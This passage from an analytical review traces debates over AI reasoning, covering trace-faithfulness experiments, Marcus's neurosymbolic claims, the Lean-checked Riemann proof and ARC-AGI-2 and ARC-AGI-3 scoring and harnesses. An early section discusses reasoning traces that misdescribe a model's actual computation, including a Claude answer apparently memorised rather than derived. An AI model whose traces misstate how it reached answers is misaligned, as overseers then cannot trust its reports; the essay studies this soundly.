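1. Some models learned from problems and solutions only.
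2. Some also learned from the solver's correct traces.
3. Some learned from corrupted traces, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem they accompanied. It is as if a student learned to find routes through one maze while copying out notes about another.

Models trained on correct traces were much more accurate than models trained on solutions alone. But they still sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution, so those solutions cannot simply have followed from the steps. Models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on problems unlike those in training.

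This is strong evidence that a trace does not have to make sense to help. One possible reason is that each extra token gives the model another pass of computation, whatever the token is, though the experiment does not establish this. The result is limited to models that learned by imitating the traces they were given. R1-Zero wrote its own traces, and training reinforced the ones that ended in right answers. A model that can learn to use nonsense could still learn to write useful traces under different training.

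DeepSeek's method gives some grounds for the group's caution. The reward for R1-Zero did not depend on the content of its reasoning, so a trace that misdescribed the model's computation would have earned the same reward as an accurate one. Chan found a likely example in River Crossing, where Claude sometimes gave a correct answer for three pairs although its trace had failed to find one. Claude also did better when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Chan thought the model had probably memorised a solution.

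Marcus presented the Apple study as strengthening both his own critique and Kambhampati's, but the group's argument creates a problem for the study's analysis of traces, which assumes that they fairly record what the model did. If they do not, a trace that wanders after reaching the solution does not show that the model's underlying computation wandered too. The study's accuracy figures are unaffected because they do not depend on the traces.

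### Evidence that traces matter

Igbinedion and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They call the habit of giving up "context anxiety". For a given model and number of discs, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the trace contained a statement about giving up. Correct answers were also 54% longer. So the trace helps predict whether an attempt will succeed. This alone does not show that the statement causes the failure, because a model might produce it when the attempt is already going wrong.

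Their training experiment comes closer to showing a cause. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on traces that led to correct Tower of Hanoi solutions with even numbers of discs, then tested it on odd numbers. They trained one version on all the correct traces and another on the same amount of data, drawn only from traces that never stated that the task was too long. With five discs, the original model solved 23 of 30 problems, the version trained on all the traces solved 14, and the version trained on the filtered traces solved 25. All the training examples had correct answers, so the content of the traces seems to have mattered a great deal. The filter may also have changed the data in other ways, for instance by favouring traces from one of the models that supplied them.

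This result is compatible with the one from *Beyond Semantics*, because a trace can influence an answer without describing how the model reached it. After writing that a task is too long, a model will tend to continue the way such texts usually do, whether or not the statement was true. Neither experiment alone shows whether the traces of large commercial models faithfully describe their computation.

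The theorem by Zhou and his co-authors suggests that models probably have to do some of the work on long problems in the text of their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on block-stacking problems also got longer in proportion to the plan, and the rules o3 stated in the ConceptARC study nearly always matched the grids it produced. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models' traces play no part in producing their answers, though they don't guarantee that each sentence means what it appears to mean.

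### Was process a new standard?

Critics were asking how models reach right answers before o1, so the question doesn't look like a goalpost moved after models started getting them right. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", his group's renaming test and Mitchell's work with ConceptARC were all earlier examples of this concern with process. In a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, several members of the Apple team had already questioned whether language models reason or match patterns.

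Before o1, critics could infer a bad process from bad answers. GPT-4 failed on renamed blocks, so it had probably been relying on familiar words. When reasoning models began to solve the renamed problems too, critics who still doubted the process needed a different kind of evidence. The experiment with corrupted traces provided some, though its result could have counted against the group's view. If nonsense traces had ruined the models' accuracy, it would have been much harder to deny that this accuracy depends on the content of the traces.

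The experiment does not support the group's earlier claim, though. "Language models cannot plan" was about whether the plans work, and a plan that a validation program has accepted works even if the text before it is misleading. An unfaithful trace is not evidence of retrieval either, since a model could compute a new answer and describe the computation badly, as people often do. In June 2025 Kambhampati told Marcus that he thought of reasoning models as learning to "approximate the unfolding of an algorithm" over longer and longer outputs. This is a considerably more generous description than the earlier one, approximate retrieval, which he does not mention in the message as Marcus quotes it.

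## July 2025 onward: Marcus's claim that neurosymbolic AI was vindicated

In the June 2025 post that quoted Kambhampati, Marcus gave language models little credit for writing programs. He wrote that a model could at best make up for its weaknesses with "outside symbolic code", and that even this was unreliable. In July he presented the same practice as vindicating what he had argued for thirty years. Programming languages are symbolic in his sense because they work with variables. He argued that if reasoning models improve when they run code, the industry has adopted neurosymbolic AI without admitting it. Whether that follows depends on how much of the improvement comes from the code and which part of the system does the reasoning.

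### From failed scaling to the July essay

In February, Marcus (2025) had argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed. He had warned in March 2022 that scaling laws, the observed relationship between how large a model is, how much it is trained, and how well it predicts text, might not hold forever. By the end of 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was making the same point and recommending longer reasoning as the next thing to scale. Marcus accepted that this would help with some problems for a while. But he thought it would probably not be enough, because developers demonstrated it mainly on mathematics and coding, the models still made things up, and they were expensive to run.

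In April, OpenAI released o3 and the economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI. Marcus replied in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that language models were "regurgitation-with-minor-changes machines". He cited a test in which o3 got only about 87% of a set of additions right.

Three months later, o3 was one of his two main exhibits. The argument of Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, runs as follows:

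1. Neural networks learn well but generalise badly, and symbolic systems do the reverse, so AI needs both.
2. Computer code is symbolic, so a language model that runs Python is a neurosymbolic system. Chollet had said the same, and called the definition universally accepted.
3. Language models with such tools do better than language models alone.
4. Making the network bigger brings smaller and smaller gains.
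5. The leading companies have therefore confirmed the value of neurosymbolic AI.

For the third step, Marcus pointed out that the Apple team had not let the models use code in the tests they failed. He also described his own trials with crosswords. A version of ChatGPT that apparently did not use code filled a grid with the rows START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS, and gave the fourth column as REACT, although it is RCRCT. When o3 used code, it produced TRASH, REPAY, APPLE, SALON and HYENA, which read the same across and down.

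His main evidence was Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's xAI launched that month. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, Grok 4 scored much higher with tools than without, and its scores without tools seemed to be levelling off.

### How much the tools added

Marcus described these results without giving percentages. xAI reported that tools raised Grok 4's score on the full exam from 25.4% to 38.6%, a large gain. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, had scored only about 3%. So with tools, Grok 4 led GPT-4o by about 36 points, and it had roughly 22 of those points without them. This comparison is crude because the models differ in many other ways.

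The tools also included web search, and many of the exam's questions depend on obscure facts. Marcus counts databases as symbolic, so he can credit the gain from search to neurosymbolic AI too, but looking up a fact is different from reasoning with symbols.

Other reasoning models had improved without any tools, including a code interpreter. R1-Zero became far better at mathematics during training, and o1-preview solved nearly all the plain Blocksworld problems. Marcus had already argued that reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI even without an interpreter, because they search, try several solutions and combine the results. This argument is unconvincing for R1, which has no separate search procedure.

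Marcus's point about training is better. The programs that graded R1-Zero's answers during training were symbolic, and they were essential to producing the model, but the finished model reasons without them.

Marcus's case is strongest for long procedures that have to be exact, such as the Tower of Hanoi with many discs or Koplow et al.'s logic task, which models handle much better when they write code.

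### Which part does the reasoning

Marcus was enthusiastic about hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI years before o3. In 2018 he described deep learning as "one tool among many", comparing it to a power screwdriver in a toolkit that also needs hammers and wrenches. In 2022 he thought it obvious that researchers should want both neural and symbolic approaches.

However, Marcus had also said what each part would do. In the 2018 paper, he proposed joining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", with symbolic systems, "which excel at inference ...". He compared deep learning to the brain's sensory areas, and symbolic systems to areas such as the prefrontal cortex.

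A language model that runs Python divides the work differently. When a user asks o3 for a crossword, the network interprets the request, determines that a program would help, chooses a method and writes the code. The interpreter, which is the symbolic part, then reliably executes the code as written, including any mistakes. The network therefore does the abstraction and much of the inference.

In a footnote to *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as adding a SAT solver, and then write that they "gloss over the point". A SAT solver is a program that checks whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Given "A or B" and "not A", it concludes that B must be true. The solver does the inference itself, whereas an interpreter only runs the program it is given. Marcus's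 claim of vindication depends on this distinction, so the paper should have discussed it in more than a footnote.

Otherwise their definition is very broad. They consider even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to be in the spirit of the approach, because its designers built geometric constraints into it. Almost any useful AI system fits a definition this broad, so it is easy to cite successes as evidence for neurosymbolic AI but hard to describe a result that would count against it.

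A study of robots comes much closer to the hybrid of 2018. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports on work by Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University, who tested robots on a version of Tower of Hanoi with blocks. In their hybrid, a neural network handled recognition and a symbolic planner helped choose the moves. The hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which it had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems never finished. It also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus's original division of labour works for this task, but he notes that the researchers built the system for one purpose, and he would like a general system that can work out what structure each task needs.

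### Surrender or vindication

Readers of the July essay soon objected to the definition. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader paraphrased the argument as "Python is symbolic, so I was right all along!" and added, "Looks like a surrender to me." The same reader wrote that, by that standard, the big AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. Another reader defended Marcus, arguing that leaders of the field had consistently denied any need for symbols.

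Marcus gives the same defence. In a May 2026 post on X, Marcus (2026) called the companies' use of such tools "absolute vindication" and predicted that people would forget they had ever argued otherwise. In another post, reproduced in traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning*, he wrote that he had explicitly said in 2018 and 2022 that deep learning would need supplementing. He counted code interpreters, tool use and harnesses as the supplement.

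The history supports part of Marcus's claim. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the symbols of classical AI to the aether, the imaginary substance that physicists once thought carried light. In 2018 he compared hybrids to an electric motor bolted onto a petrol engine, and said that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that a code interpreter is a program inside. He is right about that, and a blanket rejection of hybrids now looks mistaken. But Hinton was contrasting learning with hand-written knowledge, and o3 mostly runs programs it wrote itself, using a skill it learned from data.

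Marcus is less persuasive when he divides credit between the neural network and its symbolic tools. In April 2025 he blamed o3's bad arithmetic on the nature of language models, and in July he credited its good crosswords to Python. If he attributes every mistake to the network and every success to the symbols, no result from such a system can count in the network's favour. He had also claimed that neural networks fail outside their training distribution unless they can manipulate symbols, but showing that tools help does not establish how little a network can do without them.

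The same problem affects his argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus examined its leaked source code in April 2026 and found a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nested conditions. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But most large programs contain many conditions, and counting them does not show how much they contribute to performance. Measuring that would require running the same harness with a weaker model and the same model with a minimal harness, and Marcus reports neither experiment.

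Marcus has never claimed that a code interpreter completes his programme. In the July essay he doubts that "bolting" one onto a language model will lead to AGI, and suggests that keeping language models at the core may be a mistake. In the Claude Code essay he treats the hybrid as the first of four steps in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). The other three concern knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

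### Lists of failures, and the bets

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a more general complaint in February 2025: Marcus kept publishing lists of things AI could not do, later models kept doing those things, and models had already passed some of the limits he was criticising. Marcus's statements since then have been mixed.

| What Marcus criticised | What happened later |
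|---|---|
| Reasoning models are expensive to run (February 2025) | By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro beat o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 at about a 390th of the cost |
| Reasoning models still make things up (February 2025) | In July 2025 Marcus noted that o3 did this more than o1 |
| Language models regurgitate with minor changes (April 2025) | In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 |
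| Claude can hardly solve Tower of Hanoi with eight discs (June 2025) | Newer models still made mistakes on large towers without tools |
| The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 250,000 pages (November 2026) | Within days, Claude cut the code by 99.6% |

Todd's description fits the complaints about cost, originality and length. It fits the others poorly, because making things up and making mistakes in long procedures were lasting weaknesses. An accurate report about one model also remains accurate after a better model comes out. Marcus's critiques are weaker when he attributes a failure to the supposed nature of all language models, as he did with "regurgitation", because a later model can be a counterexample.

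Some of his predictions have also turned out well. As he had expected, the companies found that bigger pretraining runs were not enough, and they turned to training for reasoning. In December 2024 and again in February 2025 he predicted that the new methods would help most where a program can verify the answer, and the most spectacular results of 2026 were in mathematics. His February warning of a "major correction, possibly soon" in the AI market is harder to score because "possibly soon" sets no date. He was writing about a stock market correction in November 2026, but almost any later fall would have fitted the warning.

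Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage is easier to judge. Marcus and Brundage (2024) agreed on ten tasks and will settle the bet according to the state of AI at the end of 2027. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress. The tasks include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, both with little or no human involvement. Another task, which Marcus had also included in his 2022 offer to Musk, is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

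Early in 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would accomplish more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030. They apparently expected him to be right about 2027 but wrong soon afterwards. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the judges may disagree with him.

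The task about proofs looks closest to being accomplished. In August 2026 Anthropic described how Claude worked with an Anthropic employee to translate one of Claude's own results into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. That is still some way from being able to convert any proof in the literature.

### A conjecture disproved by chain of thought

Marcus himself published the evidence most awkward for his July argument. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model settled a question Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. The model found a counterexample, which mathematicians extracted from a long transcript of its reasoning and rewrote as a shorter proof.

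Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result impressive but urged skepticism, and quoted an email from Cal Newport, a computer scientist. Newport thought the real technical news was that chain of thought had done this "without the much more intricate scaffolding" of most computer-aided mathematics systems. If so, no elaborate symbolic system guided the search, and the network deserves most of the credit for the machine's part. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, attributed its success to persistence with approaches that people might have dismissed, combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

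Newport added a qualification that fits Marcus's claim better. He thought the model was probably very expensive to use, and he expected the field to move toward smaller language models with more powerful scaffolding.

### What Lean did in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was harder for everyone's theory to explain. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". The code he released is in Lean.

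A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows what Lean contributes. If the numbers are 2k and 2m, their sum is 2 × (k + m). The person writing the proof states the claim in Lean's formal language and gives k + m as the number whose double is the sum. Lean then checks that 2k + 2m equals 2 × (k + m), and rejects the proof if it does not. Lean can fill in small steps such as this algebra, but for a hard theorem somebody has to supply the strategy and the intermediate claims.

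In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release, but gave reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The solution depended on Lean, which Marcus called a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Few other fields have anything like them. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little else.

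Marcus is right that the proof was a collaboration, and that biologists and lawyers have no equivalent of Lean. Mathlib is also a good example of the explicit, structured knowledge he has long wanted AI systems to use. But the phrase "solving system" overstates Lean's role, which was mainly to check a proof that Alpöge and Claude had to find. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that many people use to write software.

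Marcus also objected that the proof was not elegant. Four days after his post, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the page count shrank in proportion, it fell from 250,000 to about 1,100. The proof is still long, but "brute force" is a less natural description of the shorter version.

The whole arrangement pairs a language model with a reliable checker, as in the LLM-Modulo framework from Kambhampati's group. It is a hybrid of neural and symbolic parts, as Marcus wanted, and he was right that the combination would be powerful. But he was apparently wrong about which part would do the reasoning. In his 2018 plan, the symbolic part was to provide the inference and abstraction, and here Claude and Alpöge provided most of both.

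### Telling the two readings apart

Soon after Marcus's 2022 article, an essay in the magazine Noema reported that many deep learning researchers were convinced that neural networks already reason symbolically. On this view, symbols matter a great deal, but a network can learn to handle them without having them built in. Evidence that symbols are useful therefore cannot show whether Marcus or these researchers are right.

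GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, shows how easily both sides can claim the same result. It writes compact symbolic notes about the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it plays them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". The notes support the Noema view at least as well as his if the network learned to write them, but they support his view better if OpenAI's engineers built a separate component to do so. As he noted, outsiders did not know how the system worked or how robust the ability was.

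In the July 2025 essay, Marcus made a prediction that does distinguish the two views. He wrote that a language model's code depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, and can therefore be "altogether flawed" on unfamiliar problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this, since nobody had a proof to copy. This evidence is not conclusive, because Alpöge was guiding the work and Lean may have rejected many flawed attempts that nobody else saw.

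Results outside mathematics would only partly test Marcus's explanation. If models made comparable discoveries in fields without a formal checker, his explanation would be seriously weakened. But if progress stayed largely within mathematics and coding, that would not prove him right, because developers also need checkable answers to train reasoning models, so both views predict faster progress in those fields.

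A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could give one model the same new theorems and equal computing time under three conditions: no access to Lean, a single Lean check at the end, and Lean's corrections after every attempted step. They would also have to exclude human guidance or hold it constant. If the model finds nearly as many valid proofs without Lean, the network is doing the reasoning and Lean is certifying it. If it finds almost none, Marcus can fairly say the symbolic part did much more than confirm the result.

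## March 2025 to December 2026: ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and Chollet's later revisions

Marcus's claim of vindication depended largely on how one describes the systems that work. Chollet's views faced a more public test, because he and ARC Prize kept releasing new puzzles that they said would show what AI still lacked. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By November 2026 the best models scored over 95% on both, at least under favourable conditions. Each release prompted complaints that Chollet was moving the goalposts.

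### When each test appeared

Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, so it was not a response to o3. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that a second version was coming. ARC Prize confirmed this in the post that reported o3's score, then launched the benchmark on 24 March 2025. The puzzles still use coloured grids, but more of them require a solver to combine several rules, or to apply a rule differently depending on what else is in the grid.

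ARC Prize also tested the new puzzles on more people. Two people had tried the private tasks of the first version, scoring 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by Chollet and others, reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that at least two people solved each task in the final set. This is a lenient definition of "easy for humans", since a task that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify.

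ARC-AGI-3 also became public before models had beaten its predecessor. ARC Prize's *Blog* lists an August 2025 report on the first 30 days of a preview. ARC Prize (2025) later gave 54% as the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2, and the full ARC-AGI-3 test followed on 25 March 2026. So neither ARC-AGI-2 nor ARC-AGI-3 was improvised in response to models beating the previous test.

### ARC-AGI-2 from under 3% to 95.8%

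The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. At high effort it answered 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one of them right. The table shows how quickly scores rose after that. Its 2025 figures after April come from ARC Prize's review of that year, and its 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | under 3% | not given |
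| December 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 Kaggle contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%. Models from three companies are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so the remaining task or two may be ambiguous or have a faulty answer.

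ARC-AGI-2 lasted little more than a year, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, an abstract for a talk in late 2025, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". He had always made this claim about pretraining, and the ARC-AGI-2 scores don't contradict it, because all the leading models were also trained for reasoning.

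### From search to refinement loops

ARC Prize's review of 2025 attributed the year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a program, tests it, and uses the result to change the program. The system repeats this until the program reproduces every demonstration. Knoop evidently wrote the review, which refers to Chollet as a co-founder, but the technical report that Chollet signed uses the same idea.

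In the puzzle where one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid, for example, a system might first propose "copy the coloured cell to the right". On the first demonstration, that turns 1 0 / 0 0 into 1 1 / 0 0. The correct output is 1 1 / 1 1, so the lower row is wrong, and the system revises its rule to "fill the grid with the colour in the left column". The new rule reproduces all three demonstrations, so the loop stops, but the rule fails on the test input. The loop can guarantee that a program fits the demonstrations, but not that it is the rule the designer intended. Mitchell's group had found the same gap in o3's answers.

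Entrants in the 2025 contest built such loops in different ways. Jeremy Berman's system wrote its programs as English instructions, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and drew on a library of useful pieces that grew as the system worked. Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per task almost 40-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

ARC Prize applied the same idea to reasoning models. It wrote that a chain of thought can be read as a program in natural language, and that a longer one allows more exploring and checking. But its length is a poor measure of how much refinement a task needs. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while its more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000.

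This account is easier to defend than Chollet's December 2024 explanation of o3, in which o3 searched through many chains of thought and a separate model judged them. A single chain that tries an idea, rejects it and tries another counts as refinement, so the account covers R1 and o1 without assuming any hidden components. The review does not mention the earlier explanation or say that it was probably wrong.

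The new account also explains less. ARC Prize counts CompressARC as a refinement system, although it is a 76,000-parameter network that trains from scratch on each puzzle and, by ARC Prize's own description, does no branching search. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. If refinement includes ordinary training, a contest entry that rewrites Python and a chatbot that writes "wait" while reasoning, it is hard to think of a successful system that would not count.

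### Reasoning tied to knowledge

In its review, ARC Prize ranked reasoning models alongside the invention of language models in importance, called them "a profound upgrade in AI capability", and wrote that they had "demonstrated non-zero fluid intelligence". Chollet had used nearly the same phrase eleven months earlier, in January 2025, to stress how little a pass on ARC-AGI-1 revealed, but ARC Prize used it to describe real progress.

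The review's main reservation was that the models' reasoning depends on what they know. It said companies could already automate a kind of task reliably, but only when the model had enough knowledge of the field and a program could check the results. Human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge", the review added, so AI still needed new ideas, including a way to separate reasoning from knowledge.

That contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about familiar things. In Peter Wason's card task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the cards show letters and numbers, but far more succeed when the rule is about who may drink alcohol, although the logic is the same. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, though it may still be large.

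The idea also marks a change from Chollet's explanation of o3, which attributed the model's success to an ability to recombine knowledge into something new. ARC Prize was now emphasising how a model's knowledge limits this ability. The two statements are compatible, because a model can recombine what it knows and still lack the knowledge it needs in a field it has barely seen. But this makes pretraining more important than Chollet's criticism of it had suggested, since most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

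### Overfitting that a private test does not prevent

Overfitting normally means a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. ARC Prize guards against it by scoring models on tasks it has never published. In December 2025 it reported a form of overfitting that this doesn't prevent. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, a model that has practised enough on public tasks, or on artificial ones like them, may do well on the hidden set without being equally good at unfamiliar problems in general.

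The evidence came from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as bare numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Gemini nevertheless wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC's software assigns to those numbers. Its training data clearly included a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize said it could not tell whether companies had trained on such material deliberately, or how much that training had helped.

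Chollet had raised this possibility in June 2024, when he told Patel that a high ARC score would mean little if a developer had generated vast numbers of similar tasks. That makes the explanation look less like an excuse for a test that was about to be beaten. In the review, ARC Prize also conceded a weakness in its own product, since private tasks, the main protection in both versions of the test, were no longer enough. Its remedy was a new format that models had not been trained on.

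### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. A player sees a grid, has a few possible actions, and gets no explanation of what the actions do or what the goal is. In the game cd82, the player has to discover that one action turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the goal is to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. ARC Prize says the format tests whether a player can explore, model how the game works, identify the goal, and plan.

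The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level, compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. Leaving aside how it combines levels into one score, the comparison is

action efficiency = median human actions / the solver's actions

Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 18, 20, 31 and 60 actions, and a sixth gives up. The median is 20, because the person who gave up does not count. An AI that needs 40 actions has an efficiency of 0.5, and one that tries every combination of buttons and needs 2,000 has an efficiency of 0.01. The measure therefore penalises brute force but does not include the time the system spends thinking between actions.

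At launch, Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) reported scores of 0.37% for Google's Gemini Pro, 0.26% for GPT, 0.25% for Claude Opus and zero for Grok, against 100% for people. At least two people had completed each game, but the average player would have scored below 100% because they did not reach the baseline in every one. In the example above, the person who took 60 actions had an efficiency of 0.33. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's published logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is believable, and even 48% is far above Gemini Pro's 0.37%.

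### What went wrong in the early attempts

In May 2026 ARC Prize reviewed 160 ARC-AGI-3 attempts by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models usually noticed what an action did but failed to use this to understand the game. By its sixth step in the game cd82, Opus had seen the bucket turn and the paint pour, but it never combined the two into a plan.

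Models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing those games' rules. Winning a level did not always help with the next one. In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, which worked because the level was forgiving. The next level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus kept applying the same theory and got stuck.

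In ARC Prize's summary, Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing them at all. In the game ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly named a mirror effect but then kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. Two months later, OpenAI suggested that the test's setup could explain the difficulty, since ARC Prize's software had been deleting the reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move.

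### What each harness lets a model remember

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize had kept its harness very simple so that every company's model played under the same conditions. OpenAI investigated after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July 2026, and found two problems.

The harness kept past moves and the short notes on them but threw away the model's private reasoning. If Sol worked out on move 12 that turning the bucket decides which side gets paint, but did not write this in its notes, it had to work it out again on move 13. The harness also dropped the oldest moves and notes once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

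OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning between moves. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

News reports compared this 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. That comparison is unsound because Opus had played the semi-private games, which seem to be harder. With the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

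Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge about its format, but said general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that this might put companies on unequal terms, but found that acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

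ARC Prize has since published results from both its standard harness, in which the model chooses which visible notes to carry forward, and a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features that the model's developer offers. The table shows semi-private scores. The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

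| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports, including one by The Next Web, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's correction, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gave the like-for-like figures as 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months. The ranking also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads under standard conditions, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the other harness.

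The results for different amounts of reasoning help to explain the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them for every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned. With the standard harness, more reasoning helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to reconstruct the game from its notes on every move. Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

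ARC Prize defends the standard harness by saying that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions too. That may be right, but the human testers faced different conditions. They had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The adapter is therefore the fairer test of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game for itself, the question that divided Chollet from the optimists. The standard harness measures something narrower, how well a model can use notes to pass on what it has learned.

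A drawback of the adapter is that it carries the model's reasoning forward in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, so outsiders know that Astra won but have little evidence of how. The compact symbolic notes that impressed Marcus come from the standard harness, where the model has to fit what it knows into a small space. In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan the movement of two coloured arms. Such notes show that it can describe a game in symbols when it needs to, but not that it reasons this way when it doesn't need to.

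### The prediction about action efficiency

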